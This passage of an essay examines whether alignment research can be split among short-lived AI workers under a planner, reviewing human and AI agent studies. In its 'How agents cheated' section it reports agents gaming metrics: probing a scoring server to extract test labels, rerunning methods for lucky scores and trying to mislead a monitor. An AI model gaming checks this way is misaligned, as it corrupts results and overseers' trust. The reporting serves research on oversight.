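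Wentworth also sets a very high standard. He accepts that some problems divide well, citing assembly lines, but argues that factored cognition can solve alignment only if people can split every necessary subproblem. A plan that uses short-lived workers can succeed by a lower standard. The planner could hand out whatever divides well and keep the rest, or give an indivisible problem to one worker whose session is long enough. However, the less the planner can hand out, the more of the difficult work it has to do itself, as the argument against the plan predicts.

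Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sees a related problem in alignment research. In his experience, four times as many highly skilled researchers don't finish the job in anything close to a quarter of the time. New people with promising ideas tend to start their own lines of work instead of speeding up existing ones. He offers a deliberately crude model in which every line of work takes 30 years to succeed, so adding more lines doesn't make the first success come any sooner. Soares tried several ways to get such researchers to work in one direction and failed, though he doesn't rule out that someone else could do it.

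His explanation is that people differ greatly in the intuitions they use to choose among a very large number of possible approaches. Forty copies of one AI model would presumably differ much less.

### Would copies of one agent divide work better?

Several people who replied to Wentworth thought that AI copies would avoid the problems of human organisations. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that identical agents trained simply to do the task would have less office politics. Wei Dai argued that the standard economic theories of why firms and markets are inefficient assume that people have different interests, and that most of the inefficiency in those theories disappears without that assumption.

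Wentworth answered that people with the same aims still lack information about one another's work. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems, even though hardly anyone was trying to take undeserved credit.

Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to report their exposure honestly, but they spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They then agreed that people could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid, which greatly reduced the negotiation. The price worked as an interface because one number replaced a long discussion of what a particular walk or dinner was worth to someone. Good intentions alone had not been enough to produce this interface, and someone had to think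 of it.

Shah's argument about set-up time is harder to answer. A human organisation that invents a good way of dividing work has to teach it to every employee, so training time grows with the number of people, whereas copies of one model need to learn it only once. If developing a procedure takes 400 hours, that is ten hours per worker when forty copies use it and six minutes when 4,000 do. AI organisations could therefore justify much more elaborate procedures than human ones can. Wentworth accepted this point, but thought that anyone relying on it should make it central to their proposal and test such procedures on people first. The benefit is also greatest for work that recurs. A procedure for comparing training methods could serve hundreds of projects, but an unfamiliar question might need a new one.

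Another reply is to skip the initial split. The person at the top could send the whole question to many teams that try different approaches, while other teams criticise and summarise their work, so that no single bad division would ruin the project. The participant who suggested this pointed out that HCH doesn't have to be efficient and could spend more than 99 percent of its effort on checking. Science is somewhat similar, with many groups failing for each one that succeeds.

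Giving many teams the whole question protects the project from one planner's poor choice of how to divide it, but each team then has to search for a good division. If the question is wrong, every team starts from the same mistake. A team of short-lived workers would also have to divide the question eventually, unless one worker could answer it in a single session.

Dividing work badly can still be better than not dividing it. One programmer in the debate estimated from a handful of projects, using what they called a "crackpot" model, that a team's output grows with roughly the square root of its size. Forty workers would then produce about six times as much as one. That would be a poor return on forty salaries, but it might be acceptable to a developer running forty copies of a cheap AI model.

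### Ten minutes at a time

Ought, a research organisation that studied factored cognition, tried an extreme version of divided work between September and November 2018. Volunteers solved programming puzzles in relay. Each player had ten minutes with a shared notes document and code editor before someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought's team thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

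The 103 programmers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. That comes to 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per puzzle. At the slowest solo speed, 90 minutes per puzzle, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 puzzles. This comparison is unfair to the relay, because the players were spread thinly and only 25 of the 40 puzzles had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program wrongly marked a digit as absent, and the bug was still there when the last player stopped. The puzzle was so complicated that it was difficult to understand the program and find the bug in ten minutes. On another puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only one hundred-millionth, which didn't count as a solution.

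One player recalled being handed a ten-page document with no clear next step. Sometimes reading what others had tried took the whole ten-minute turn. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. That job suited a short-lived worker because it fitted into one turn and didn't require understanding the puzzle, but an earlier player had to identify it as part of the puzzle.

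A participant told Wentworth that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve a whole puzzle in a single turn. Ought didn't report this pattern, so this account is still one person's recollection, reported secondhand.

The team that ran the experiment concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They said "probably" because they had made no rigorous comparison. Players might have learned to divide the puzzles better with practice. The relay also used ordinary documents instead of purpose-built software, and it passed the work from one player to the next. In the tree structure that Ought tested the following year, people work on separate subquestions and don't see the rest. Ben Goldhaber, who led the relay project, later wrote that he couldn't tell whether the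 puzzles, the teams or the software had caused the poor results.

Shah had predicted that a hard puzzle would go badly, because explaining a difficult problem takes a long time, even to a copy of yourself. He would have been considerably more optimistic with 30 minutes per person instead of ten. He also believed that Ought chose demanding tests because success on them would have supported a case for safety, and that failure therefore didn't show that factored cognition was hopeless.

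Session length matters because reading the notes takes the same amount of time however long the session is. If it takes eight minutes, a ten-minute player has 20 percent of the session left for new work, while a worker with four hours has 97 percent. An AI worker also reads much faster than a person. The relay is therefore weak evidence against using forty AI workers with four-hour sessions, since any of them would have had time to look for that bug. It is better evidence that a chain of workers doesn't automatically correct its mistakes, even when 41 people have had the chance to do so.

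Crowd work gives evidence from longer projects with more planning. On crowdsourcing platforms, somebody usually divides the work in advance and gives each person a small, separate task. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers in six online teams following such plans on web development projects. The plans helped the workers coordinate, but often stopped them from adapting when the project turned out differently than expected. The researchers suggest that complex work may always require such adaptation, in which case fixed plans will never be enough. Six teams are too few to establish this, but the departments that designed the British navy's battleship had similar trouble.

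If the plan has to change as results arrive, either the planner must keep revising it or the workers must have some freedom to depart from it. The argument against short-lived workers assumes that the planner will make the revisions, but research seems to require a good deal of freedom for the workers.

### Framing inside a small task

Suppose a worker is given the seemingly self-contained task of finding out how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, a chemical they release to signal to one another. The worker has to return one number, but published sources give values of about one millisecond and about ten milliseconds, and both measurements can be repeated.

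Wentworth gave the example in a comment responding to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, in which Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. The comment appears in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*. Wentworth had come across the two numbers while reading about neuroscience.

As far as Wentworth could tell, the shorter time came from researchers who had timed how long the chemical took to clear from the gap between two cells, and had assumed that it cleared because the cells reabsorbed it. He thinks that most of it drifts out of the gap, and that reabsorption takes longer. He is not a neuroscientist and offers this explanation tentatively, but his point doesn't depend on whether it is right.

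He imagines a researcher called Emma who trusts only experiments and never asks what a measurement means. Emma repeats both experiments and gets one millisecond and ten milliseconds again. She tries other methods, and most give about ten. She eventually concludes that biology is messy and that results sometimes depend on the method. All her observations are correct, but she misses the explanation because finding it requires asking whether one of the experiments measures reabsorption at all.

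Deciding what a measurement measures is problem framing, and here it comes up in a task that the planner may have thought needed no framing. A worker who answered "one millisecond" and cited a published paper would probably pass a routine check. Wentworth thinks such mistakes are common. When he reads an experimental machine learning paper, he assumes by default that the researchers aren't measuring what they think they are, and he complains that AI summaries tend to repeat the misunderstanding.

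Carlsmith replied that coming up with an idea differs from evaluating it. It takes conceptual thinking to suspect that the chemical leaves the gap before the cells reabsorb it, but once an AI has suggested this, biologists can plausibly test it. He reserves "conceptual research" for questions on which neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so the neurotransmitter problem counts as ordinary science. He expects companies to have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at ordinary science.

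Wentworth agreed about the commercial pressure but not about the checking. A person can usually verify an AI's report that a paper has confused two quantities, but has no comparable way to verify a report that nothing is wrong. He sees the same gap in HCH, where nobody can notice a missing question without already knowing it. Carlsmith answered that, unless the AI is scheming, getting it to suggest everything important is a problem in every field, so it is no obvious reason to single out alignment.

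The example is evidence against assigning all the hard work to the planner. Somebody planning the neuroscience project could not have listed "check whether clearing means reabsorption" as a task without already suspecting the mistake. The worker reading the papers is more likely to catch it, but needs the skill to do so. Short-lived workers must therefore have some of the skill that premise 1 assigns to the planner.

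Giving workers that much judgement has a safety drawback. In the deception project, a scorer who knows the project's purpose is more likely to notice that the definition is too narrow, but also knows what a false result would achieve. Part of the safety case for short-lived workers was that they often wouldn't know this.

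## How much of the choosing, framing and planning can AI do now?

The second premise of the argument is that choosing questions, framing them and splitting up the work take great capability. Experiments on AI can test this more directly than studies of people can, because researchers can give the same model both the planning and the tasks that workers would do. If the model does the workers' tasks well but fails at the planning, then planning needs more capability, at least in AI. If it does both about equally well, the premise loses support.

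Many impressive results don't allow this comparison because people did most of the planning before the AI started. In some projects, they supplied an exact question and a test for the right answer. In others, they supplied a measure to improve, a question without a measure, or just a sentence naming a broad area.

### Problems that people posed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that they contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

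People had settled nearly everything a planner would have to decide. They supplied the problems, and success was easy to define because a proof either works or doesn't. The Xena Project's *... and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

The model still had to find its own approach to each problem. One example is a conjecture by Courtade and Kumar about a string of random bits and a noisy copy of it, in which some of the bits have flipped. The conjecture is that no yes-or-no fact about the original is revealed better by the copy than the value of a single bit of the original. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) describes four proofs of the conjecture, one from OpenAI's collection and three by researchers working with AI. In one of the three, AI systems produced the proof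 and its detailed derivations while the researchers gave only high-level direction and feedback.

Finding such a proof requires representing the problem in a new way, so AI can do some difficult framing. But as with the mutilated chessboard, this framing was part of the worker's job.

OpenAI has also published success rates for more ordinary research tasks that its staff hand to agents. In October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for serving models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

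These are success rates for workers on tasks that somebody had already decided were worth doing. If the forty tasks in the imaginary deception project were of this length and of average difficulty, about 18 would succeed without help, and the planner would have to notice and repair the other 22. Given the gap between 79 and 25 percent, a planner that assumed all technical tasks were about equally hard for the workers would divide the work badly.

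### Choosing a direction under a fixed measure

In a study that Anthropic published in spring 2026, people fixed the measure but let agents decide how to improve it. The topic was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had the weak model label pairs of chatbot replies according to which was better, and trained the strong model on those imperfect labels. They measured success as the share of a gap:

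performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student's score is the strong model's accuracy after this training, the teacher's score is the weak model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that recovers 0.23 of the gap is right 64.6 percent of the time, and one that recovers 0.97 is right 79.4 percent.

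In the study's main result, two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. The agents could invent new methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server without limit and keep whatever happened to do well on the test questions.

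Results on new material are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

When Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The two accounts disagree about which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the best one may not have been tested. The researchers also suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely for the method to work.

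The study also tested how much planning the agents needed. In the main experiment, people gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that look inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches and progressed more slowly, but they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

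Wen and colleagues tracked the crowding by sorting every idea into one of eleven families and computing the entropy of the mixture:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*. *H* is 0 if all nine agents work on the same family, and log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, if each works on a different one. The hints kept the entropy from collapsing.

More detailed planning made results worse. When the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, from proposing ideas through planning and coding to analysis, agents did worse than with no prescribed workflow. Without one, they would run a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full experiment, which the fixed sequence didn't allow. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also led to much worse results, partly because agents wasted effort on many ideas that sounded principled but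 didn't work. Both findings come from development runs that the researchers didn't repeat at full scale, but they match what happened to the online crowd workers whose fixed plans stopped them from adapting.

In this study, the useful part of planning took one vague sentence per agent. Writing nine such sentences doesn't need great capability, and the agents did the rest of the planning themselves.

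### Does a researcher's idea help?

Chen and colleagues had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, and tested directly whether human guidance improves the choice of direction. They collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours, from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper about at least one of the behaviours. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

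The first comparison was between the researchers' ideas, implemented as written, and the best method the agents found. The agents' method did better on all seven behaviours, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers had no chance to see results and revise, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring rule was also harsh on first attempts, since a method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

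The second comparison is fairer. Thirty new runs each began with one of the human ideas, which the agent had to implement faithfully and could then refine or leave for something else. In another thirty runs, on the same behaviours and models, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups could learn from results, and they did about equally well. Giving a team of five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

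Both groups started from the same survey of published work and relied on it heavily, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without human research. For sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in to a user's mistaken belief, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on one earlier paper. When the researchers removed the survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, although that was a single run. The experiment therefore shows that one more human idea adds little once the agents have read a survey of existing ones.

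The agents' choices were also not obviously less original than the human ideas. An AI judge gave their winning methods novelty scores of 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, against 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the researchers accepted only methods that the judge rated as novel, the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and their benchmark performance was as good or better. In a separate behavioural audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

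The finding about different starting directions seems to conflict with the spring study, where spreading the agents out helped a great deal. The August agents ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had the literature survey from the start, either of which might have made human hints unnecessary. The problems also differed, and no experiment has separated these explanations, so agents may still sometimes need someone to spread them out.

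In its summary of the spring study, Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might compensate for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work. This works only if someone can recognise a good result, as in the earlier calculation about answering fifty questions. In both studies, good results could be identified using the measure.

In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that was also larger than the ones the agents usually worked on. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. People had again chosen the audit and the ten behaviours.

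### How agents cheated

Agents can also exploit a fixed measure. In the weak-to-strong study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need the teacher there either.

Other agents extracted the correct labels from the scoring server. An agent would submit a full set of predictions, change one of them and submit again. If the score rose, the new label was right, and if it fell, the old one was. Agents did this for the five test questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was as strict as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

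The researchers had put substantial effort into making the tasks hard to game, but none of them had predicted these hacks. They caught and disqualified the entries. Choosing a measure for capable workers includes working out how those workers might exploit it, a part of framing that experienced people found hard.

The August study used stricter rules. An AI monitor read each method's code before it ran, and a further check afterwards covered the agents' reasoning and actions. The checks flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 cases the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method, a rerun that got a lucky score, reached the top three for its behaviour.

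The 2.4 percent covers only the cheating that the checks caught. Opus 4.8 confirmed each case and also powered the agents, so it may share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

### A question without a measure

Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody gave it a measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the central question of one of two unpublished papers, without the paper or its findings. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data fall outside what a model for tabular data can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and computing power for experiments.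 The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as reviewers for a leading AI conference would.

They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were also good and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But they abandoned them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

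The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and across about fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of reconsidering the approach. Viet Nguyen, one of the human graders, objected that an agent had tried a few signals that failed and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

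This is the closest available comparison between the two kinds of work. The same model had done better than experienced researchers' first attempts when it could use a score to see which ideas were working. Without a score, it did the workers' part of a project but failed at the decisions a planner would have to make: when to give up an idea, when a result was good enough and which criticism mattered most.

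Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so they weren't unique to Opus. Kirgis and colleagues tested the models of mid-2026, and their result may not hold for later ones. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the team plans to repeat the test.

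The software around a model can also make a large difference. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested Station, an environment in which six agents propose their own research directions, run experiments, and write papers for one another. They gave the agents the main question from each of three published papers and the materials for studying it, but no internet access. They had already divided each paper's findings into ten to twelve parts so they could count how many the agents rediscovered.

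They ran the same test on two systems with a central AI planner. In Codex Multiagent-v2, one agent hands out tasks to the others, while AI Scientist-v2 has a controller that manages a branching search through possible experiments.

| Question given to the agents | Findings to recover | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI trained on a box-pushing puzzle form internal plans? | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
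| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How does a neural network trained to recall past inputs represent time? | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

Station recovered 62.7 percent of the findings on average. The models may have seen some of these papers in training, but that can't explain the differences between systems, since the other systems used some of the same models. Station's agents also made findings about how traits pass from one model to another through unrelated data that match those in a human paper released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

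Two features of Station addressed the weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found. A supervisor agent approved each research proposal and held its author to it for a fixed period, allowing a change of direction only in exceptional cases. All agents also had to pause periodically to consider whether human researchers would find their work important. Without these two features, recovery on the puzzle question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent.

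Part of what looked like poor judgement was therefore a lack of persistence, which a simple rule can correct. The supervisor had less control than the planner in the argument, because it couldn't run experiments or publish papers and the agents still chose their own directions.

Station's agents still often chose badly. An author of the paper on the puzzle rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave 18 of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The proposals concentrated on small details that would have revealed little about the main question. On the question about time, the original paper had set out to explain how the network remembers and forgets, but agents drifted towards improving the network's memory, which gave them a clear score to work on. Du and Chung compare this to searching under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

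### Letting AI choose the question

Even in Station, people supplied the main question. Tian and Narayanan propose a scale for recording who formulated a problem:

- **F-0:** a person states the problem precisely enough that the AI only has to look for a solution.
- **F-1:** a person supplies a field, a broad aim or a first question, and the AI proposes a subproblem or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research.
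- **F-2:** a person gives only broad guidance about the field. The AI identifies a question and explains why it is new and significant before anyone selects it.

They applied the scale to recent AI-assisted results in information theory, including the two manuscripts on the subject from OpenAI's collection. All 24 entries in their table are F-0. Their sample comes from one field, where famous conjectures offer plenty of ready-made problems, and they point out that researchers might not want to say that an AI had posed the question. The table shows what people have used AI for so far, and it would look the same whether AI was bad at posing questions or nobody had asked it to.

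*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs in which an agent wrote candidate questions, checked and scored them, chose one, did the research and wrote a paper. Nobody filtered the output or gave research advice. The instructions named only a broad area, social problems that open data can help to study, and required the agent to record why it thought a question was new and important. The runs therefore seem to meet the definition of F-2.

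The agents wrote 77 candidate questions and chose five. They discarded most of the others for practical or logical reasons. Some needed technology the agent couldn't access, such as a question about whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, which had the second-highest score in its run. For others, there were no public data to check an answer against, the answer followed from how the study defined its terms, or somebody had already done much the same work.

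These are sensible reasons, but Fujimura had written most of them into the procedure. The agent followed about 2,400 words of instructions on how to formulate a question, which were based on failures in earlier runs. The procedure also narrowed the choice. Four of the five final questions used the same kind of satellite data, because it was recent, public and well documented.

The earlier runs show how much a person can decide with a sentence or two about the research area.

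| What the instructions included about the area | What the agent proposed | What it chose to study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two mathematics questions | A classical probability problem |
| Computer science, for future AI research agents to read | 16 of 19 questions about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, for people working in the field | 9 of 15 questions about computer systems | Saving work with caches |
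| Any field, with a hint about problems in society and open data | 14 of 15 questions about problems in society | Measuring pollutants in drinking water |

These weren't controlled comparisons, since the model and other instructions also changed between some of the runs. But in the third of these runs, seven of the 15 questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, topics that resembled the limits the instructions had placed on the agent's own computer. Given little guidance about what matters, the agent appears to have taken its topics from its surroundings.

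The five final papers were competent but unexciting. Two AI reviewers gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, and rated their questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Nobody has compared these scores with human judgements of the same papers, so they are weak evidence of quality. But Fujimura reaches a similar view, that the system is weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't already fixed by the design.

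Running many agents may not produce a wider range of questions. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that the models converged on similar ones. They attribute this partly to training that rewards responses people find familiar. If they are right, forty workers proposing questions would give the planner far fewer than forty independent ideas, even if the workers used models from different companies.

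### Choosing what to measure

A mistake in the measure ruined the imaginary deception project, and there is much less evidence about whether AI can choose a measure. In both Anthropic studies, people chose the measure before any agent started. Bisht and colleagues describe the same division of labour in the search for better battery materials. An AI system can generate materials with any property a user specifies, but someone has to decide whether the main obstacle is conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture. They limit their argument to the natural sciences, where checking an answer is slow, and accept that AI can work more independently in mathematics.

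*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested one small part of the choice. The researchers invented a task in which a program has to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of coloured shapes, and built 20 datasets for it at five levels of difficulty. Two AI research systems then had to choose four of them for evaluating a method. The datasets had random names, but in some runs the systems could also see the best score supposedly achieved on each, which revealed the easy ones.

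AI Scientist-v2 made 47.1 percent of its choices from the easiest level when it was given those scores and 18.0 percent when it wasn't, which is close to the 20 percent expected from random choice. The other system, Agent Laboratory, did not choose by difficulty. In 82.4 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list, whatever their order.

Both systems used models that are now well out of date, and current ones might choose more carefully. The experiment also shows that a bad choice is hard to catch from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor look for this and three other kinds of methodological failure. It was right 51 percent of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74 percent of the time when it could also read the logs and code.

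Fujimura's runs are more encouraging. Before starting its main study, the agent sent its five best questions to a different AI model for criticism. The criticism never changed which question the agent chose, but it changed the comparison or the measure every time. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, the agent had planned to use one map both to adjust its estimates and to test them. The critic pointed out that any errors in the map would affect both steps, and the agent switched to farmers' own declarations. This improved the framing, but a reviewing model later objected that the declarations were also serving both as the truth and as the labels for checking it.

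A circular measure is easier to spot than an omission from a definition, because the circularity is visible in the plan. To notice the omission, the planner in the deception project would have had to think of a kind of deception that its plan never mentioned. Chen and colleagues see a related limit to their own method. Agents that improve benchmark scores can't address failures that have no benchmark, because the failures are new or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to write one. One remedy the researchers propose is a system that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation, but somebody would still have to find those examples.

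Human researchers don't set a very high standard for choosing measures either. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million research papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63 percent. They attribute the narrowing to a habit of studying whatever is easy to quantify.

The second premise therefore looks weak for one part of the planner's job, choosing a direction. On a measure written by people, Opus 4.8 did about as well with its own choice of direction as with an experienced researcher's, so people no longer have a clear advantage here, and the choice doesn't require a planner more capable than its workers. The premise is more plausible for judging progress without a score, where the same model failed, though Station's simple rules recovered some of the loss. None of these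 studies ran the experiment that would settle whether AI can write the measure itself. That experiment would give an AI only a worry, such as that a model might be misleading its users, and have it write the definition and the tests. People could then check whether those tests caught kinds of deception that they had found independently.

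## Does the planner have to be long-lived?

According to Premise 3, choosing, framing and splitting research questions requires a planner that persists for the whole project. A six-month project does need something to keep it coherent for six months. Whether that has to be one AI depends on what "long-lived" means, and the term can mean four things that don't have to occur together.

### Four kinds of length

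Running time is how long an instance works before it ends. Memory is how far back it can draw on earlier work, including through notes. Reach is how far ahead its plans extend. The training horizon is how far ahead developers trained it to care, by rewarding it for outcomes that far in the future.

| Planner | Running time | Memory | Reach | Training horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a two-year research plan and ends | One hour | One hour | Two years | A reviewer's score at the end of the hour |
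| Restarts workers that have crashed | Six months | Ten minutes | A few minutes | Whether each restart worked |
| Takes over the project each morning from a file of notes | One day | Six months, through the file | The end of the project | A reviewer's score at the end of the day |
| Runs the whole project and learns from how it turns out | Six months | Six months | Two years | Whether the method still works a year later |

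The planner in the first row could spend its hour planning the deception project and would end before the first worker started. It might schedule tests on small models for the first six months, tests on larger ones for the next six, and a repeat on new models in the second year.

Writing such a plan doesn't require training on two-year outcomes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has pointed out that language models learn by predicting the next word, yet have a reasonable understanding of how the world develops over long periods.

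The training horizon probably matters most for scheming. If developers reward a planner for results a year later, it has a reason to do things today that help only then, including things it would want to hide. Training on a short horizon doesn't guarantee that the planner will have only short-term aims, but it doesn't reward longer-term ones.

### Planning as a service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI doesn't have to be a single agent with its own goals. People could get the same abilities from a collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as developing new services or planning.

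Drexler's main example is engineering design. One system discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the client's wishes into a technical specification. Others generate, simulate and score candidate designs, and a shared library keeps the results for later projects. Together they do a planner's work, but none has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. As in HCH, each part answers a limited question, although Drexler's parts are specialised systems instead of copies of one person.

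A planning service could still manipulate the people it advises. Suppose developers score an adviser by the results of its advice. Its expected score is

*p* × *V*

where *p* is the chance that the client accepts the plan and *V* is the expected value of the plan if the client does. An honest description of a plan worth 10 might persuade half of all clients, for an expected score of 5. An exaggerated one might persuade nine tenths of them, for a score of 9. Drexler's remedy is to score the adviser on *V* alone. The plan then scores 10 however many clients accept it, so exaggeration earns nothing.

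This works only if someone can estimate *V* without being misled by the same exaggeration, which is hard for a research plan that nobody has tried. Drexler also warns that companies competing for customers may end up with advisers that give appealing advice instead of good advice.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapted the idea to language models. Several models propose plans in response to a prompt that states the goal and the budget. Other models criticise and compare the proposals to help people choose, and most proposals are thrown away. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while monitors report on its progress and people revise it.

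Because one system writes the plan and another carries it out, the plan has to be in a form the second system can follow. People can often read it too, and they can reject it if its explanation is poor. A single agent that both plans and acts could do so without revealing its plan.

Drexler emphasises that dividing the roles doesn't limit the ability of the systems that fill them, so a planning service could be the most capable AI in existence. Soares objected that splitting AI into services achieves little, because either the services lack what makes intelligence powerful, or one of them has enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem. His objection is to the planner's capability and would apply equally to a planner that ran for five minutes, so it doesn't show that planning requires persistence.

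Another reader worried that a collection of mostly well-behaved systems could still drift, because each part competes for a larger budget. Drexler's essay contains no experiments that would settle either objection.

### Long plans from short aims

Carlsmith makes a similar case for alignment research. Much of the work consists of writing papers, running short experiments, finding bugs and testing security, all of which people and other AIs can supervise over fairly short periods. None of this work seems to need an AI that cares about the distant future.

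The harder case is a long project that people couldn't plan themselves. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and has no idea how. An AI suggests a plan, and further steps as circumstances change. It cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion and isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward. If the person can recognise good next steps, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead to a billion dollars.

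The result is a year-long strategy beyond the person's own ability, from an AI that never cares about anything later than its next reward. Carlsmith says it may be best to think of this AI as a succession of agents, each with a very short horizon.

Its failures should also be less dangerous. If the person is easily fooled, the AI will suggest plans that look good but don't work, because looking good earns the reward. It has no reason to suggest plans that help an AI take over. It could still propose an attractive but flawed definition of deception.

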